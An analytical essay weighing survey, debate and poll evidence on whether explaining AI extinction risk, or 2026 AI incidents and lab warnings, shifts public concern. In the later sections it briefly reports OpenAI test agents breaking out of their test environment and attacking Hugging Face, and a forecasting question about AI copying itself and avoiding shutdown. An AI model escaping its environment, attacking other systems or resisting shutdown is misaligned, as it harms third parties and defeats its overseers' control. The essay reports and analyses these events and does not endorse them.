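The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the danger of AI makes people more worried. Newcomers at one public talk became more worried, but well-informed sceptics who argued about AI for months hardly changed their minds. The accidents and warnings of 2026 affected the polls less than either those who warn about AI or those who dismiss the danger might have expected. People who warn about AI often assume that others dismiss the danger because they haven't studied it. If so, a good explanation should worry most of them, and so should news of an AI system escaping from its makers.

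### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had collected from colleagues. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, which might make them better at understanding what people want. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

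*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares) reports survey answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended the event. Before and after it, each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it. Newcomers' answers changed the most.

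| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only one person had heard nothing. The newcomers' 12-point rise comes from nine people, and would result if each had moved up one range in the middle of the scale, where the midpoints are 20 points apart. The experts' fall comes from two people and could easily be chance. The rise in the whole audience is unlikely to be chance because the changes were much too lopsided.

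Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. A simpler explanation is that the experts already knew the argument. If the dentist had been there, Soares would have told her several things she didn't know, but someone who had already read his book and made up her mind had no reason to change it when he repeated the argument aloud. So the experts' answers don't show that they were stubborn or that they had found a flaw in the argument.

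Before the talk, people who knew little about the argument gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot, and afterwards they tended to give higher ones. This doesn't fit the idea that ignorance makes people dismiss the risk, but the audience was a poor test of it, because people who find the risk silly don't usually go to a talk about a book with that title.

The study also had no control group, so it can't show how the answers would have changed if Soares had talked about something else. He is one of its two authors. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also want to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The second survey came straight after the event, too early to show whether the change lasted.

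A less obvious problem is that the organisers waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known before it. Someone whose mind Soares had just changed might well decide that they had known very little. If several people did this, it would have created part of the pattern in the table.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the general rise as a sign that people had gained clarity. But people can also feel sure because they have heard only one side, as Scott Alexander did after reading Velikovsky, until he read the rebuttals.

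### Debates and tournaments

In June 2023, a Toronto audience heard a more evenly matched argument at one of the Munk Debates. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand. By the end, LeCun and Mitchell had gained a few percentage points.

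The shift was small, and it went the opposite way from the one at Harvard. The two evenings differed in too many ways for a close comparison, but if hearing more about the subject always made people more worried, the Toronto audience should have moved towards Bengio. The results fit better with the idea that listeners respond to whichever case they have just heard argued well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave participants months to reconsider their forecasts. Experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and read one another's reasons, and the organisers offered money for persuading others. Few people changed their minds, and at the end the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Superforecasters are good at forecasting partly because they revise their views readily,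 so closed-mindedness is an unlikely explanation. However, the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, when it was easier to think of powerful AI as remote.

The Institute then tried to find out what the two sides disagreed about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a structured dialogue among 22 people. The concerned group, all of them experts in the field, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other's view, and the Institute found little sign that they had misunderstood each other.

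Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even answering it was likely to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many of the sceptics therefore accepted that AI could go terribly wrong, but expected the world to change much more slowly than the concerned group did. The groups also disagreed about how far an argument about an unprecedented technology should outweigh the ordinary experience that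 predicted upheavals seldom arrive on time. More explanation won't settle that disagreement, because it comes from different priors.

The sceptics in the dialogue had studied the argument more closely than almost anyone outside the field and still rejected it, so studying the argument doesn't always make people worry. We can't infer from the dialogue how often it does, because the Institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, and they are probably harder to persuade than the dentist.

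### Do people who know more worry more?

The best evidence for the view that sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't read enough about it is Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument.

But 78% of the same experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if that includes everyone who knew the term, at least 57% of the sample agreed without having heard of one of the main reasons for concern. Many experts evidently agree for other reasons or adopt their colleagues' view.

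Surveys of the public have produced conflicting results on whether knowledge of AI is correlated with concern about it. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants reported how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were about 16 possible problems. Self-reported knowledge had almost no correlation with average concern (−0.06). This is weak evidence about extinction, because the average includes concern about scams, job losses and low-quality content as well as superintelligence. Only ten participants called themselves experts, too few to detect a difference that appears only among experts.

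When pollsters ask about extinction itself, people who say they know more tend to be more worried. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults, in which 36% of all respondents and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race. In an early YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

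Frequent users are more optimistic about AI's effect on the country. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey in which 29% of heavy users expected the effect over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. The two results are compatible, because people who use AI every day may think it is more powerful, and so expect more good from it and also take the worst case more seriously. Greater use doesn't seem to have improved Americans' overall opinion of AI, since the Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that use was rising while opinions got worse.

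### Which came first?

None of these correlations can show that learning about the risk makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to learn about it. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 are worried about extinction from AI. Thirty of them read a book about it, as do 27 of the other 900, and the book changes nobody's mind. A pollster would find that 53% of readers are worried (30 out of 57), compared with 7% of non-readers (70 out of 943). She might wrongly conclude that the book made people worry.

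Some readers probably do change their minds, but the pollster can't tell which ones. Field's survey may have the same problem, because an expert who thinks the idea is silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

Trends over time are also weak evidence that learning more changes people's minds. An infographic from the campaign group Research!America is titled "As Americans Learn More, They Are Growing More Concerned About the Risks of Artificial ...". In its chart, the share of Americans who chose a statement about AI's risks over one about its potential to improve life rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. The chart doesn't measure what anyone learned. Americans have probably learned more about AI since 2020, but they have also seen layoffs, deepfakes and data centres, which may have made them more concerned.

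An experiment could settle whether learning more changes people's minds. A researcher could recruit 6,000 adults for a study about "technology", so that nobody joins out of interest in AI, and ask each of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction. She would then randomly assign them to four groups of 1,500. The first would spend three hours studying the best case that AI could cause extinction, the second the best case against, and the third both. The fourth would read about something unrelated, such as the history of bridges. She would test what they had understood, and ask for their estimates again the next day and six months later.

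Because people are assigned their reading at random, the groups should start out much alike, and worried people can't choose to join the first one. If people dismiss the risk because they haven't studied it, the third group should end up more worried than the fourth. If the first group becomes more worried, the second less, and the third doesn't change, people are being swayed by whichever side they read. With groups of this size, the researcher would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more. The researcher would also have to follow up the people who quit halfway, since many might be sceptics who lost patience.

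Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments also assigned people to groups at random, but participants read for only a few minutes and answered straight away. In Coleman and colleagues' second experiment, people trained to think about small probabilities gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction, so some kinds of learning may make people less worried.

### The break-ins and warnings of 2026

Events may change people's minds even if arguments don't. The Argument, discussing its poll of May and June 2026, suggested that opinion can change quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion. Most Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, but polls didn't show how badly overturning the ruling would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that voters wouldn't care about AI until there was a crisis.

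Something like such an accident happened within six weeks. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the website Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic early in the month, and his colleague Evan Hubinger then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

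In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. To see whether the news changed their minds, we need polls that asked the same question before and after it.

### What people thought before July

The Annenberg survey is an unusually clean baseline because it ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI identified its agents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had interviewed 1,241 of the same people in February and March. Between the two rounds, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to about 40%, a change small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area, a visible local issue, rose from 49% to 61% in four months without any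 escaped agents to prompt it. A change that a pollster finds between spring and autumn may therefore have begun well before the break-ins.

The political divide over AI also opened before July. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that 63% of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 45% in 2023, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. YouGov found in September that liberals were much more worried about AI ending humanity than they had been in 2023. Because that comparison goes back to 2023, much of the rise may also have come before the summer.

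Pew's largest change came earlier still, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in its 2022 survey to 52% in 2023. The share then stayed within a point or two of that for three years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT spread and the first extinction warnings made news, so the rise could have come from using AI, reading about it, or both.

### What changed afterwards

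Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI's effect on their day-to-day lives before and after the break-ins and the warnings. Opinion shifted much more in the year before the break-ins than in the six months around them. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% said in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good, up 11 points from April 2025. By the end of September the figure was 53%, which the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed.

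But the dentist can read about escaped agents and still find a chatbot useful for writing letters. People often judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on themselves. In the Clearer Thinking survey, Travis M. found that 43% were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Similarly, in an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If Quinnipiac keeps asking its question about human survival, the answers will be a better test of whether events change people's minds.

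The Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest to isolating the effect of the September warnings, because its previous round was in August, after the break-ins had become news. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But the September sample was 1,277 people, so a three-point difference could be due to chance. If the warnings affected answers to this question, the effect was small.

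The Existential Risk Observatory found a clearer rise with its open-ended question about extinction. Its latest round was in August 2026, after the break-ins but before Coxon resigned. The Observatory's report suggests that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" may have caused the rise. That's a reasonable guess, and we would expect news to affect this measure first, since people list what comes to mind. But the previous round was about eight months earlier, and the break-ins were in the news for only the last few weeks of that time.

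| Question | Before | After | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42%, Feb–Mar 2026 | 40%, June–July 2026 | Neither OpenAI's admission nor the September warnings |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49%, Feb–Mar 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | The same |
| List AI as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, Dec 2025 | 34%, Aug 2026 | The break-ins, and months of other AI news |
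| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times) | 36%, Aug 2026 | 39%, Sept 2026 | The September warnings |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, Mar 2026 | 53%, Sept 2026 | The break-ins and the warnings |

Other polls from September seem to show more alarm, but they give less evidence of what caused it. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) notes that Politico's pollsters interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, while Anthropic's warnings were in the headlines. In that poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken a few days later, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both polls were taken after the break-ins and the warnings,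 so even a sharp rise in concern since the spring couldn't be attributed to one rather than the other.

Comparing different polls can't reliably fill the gap, because their questions differ. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned around 1 March that AI would eventually take control of humans. Six months later, 63% of Americans told Politico's pollsters that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The 11-point difference may come entirely from the wording, which may even change which party is more worried. In the Fox poll, Republicans were among the most worried groups, at 58%, but in a YouGov survey from the same weeks, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to worry that a technology would end the human race, by 46% to 37%.

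### Why a break-in might change so little

The break-ins may have taught people mainly that AI can hack computers, a narrower lesson than campaigners hoped. In the ABC poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any danger The Pulse of NH lists, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. OpenAI's agents had just hacked a secure computer system and nobody had died, so we would expect this ranking if people judged the risks by what happened in that incident. But hacking might already have topped the list in the spring.

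Most people also couldn't see the effects of the incident for themselves. In 1994 anyone with a small telescope could see the marks a comet had left on Jupiter, but few of the people who read about the attack on Hugging Face had ever used the site. Many of them were already worried, so the news could only confirm what they thought.

Even someone who responded sensibly to the break-ins might give a pollster the same answer as before. Suppose the dentist thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction. She decides that an accident like this was twice as likely to happen if the warnings are right as if they are wrong. Her estimate should then rise to about 2%, but she would still call the risk low.

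The best way to measure the effect of an event is to survey the same people before and after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center kept 93% of its respondents between its two rounds, and a third round in the autumn would show which of them had changed their minds since July. Comparing people who had heard about the break-ins with people who hadn't would be less useful, because people who worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it, so the two groups may have differed before the break-ins.

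The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's dialogue would be even better people to ask, because they said in 2023 what would change their minds. One of the participants' questions was about whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into another company's systems, which is part of what that question was meant to detect. However, the sceptics said that even a full "yes" to the question should change their views only slightly.
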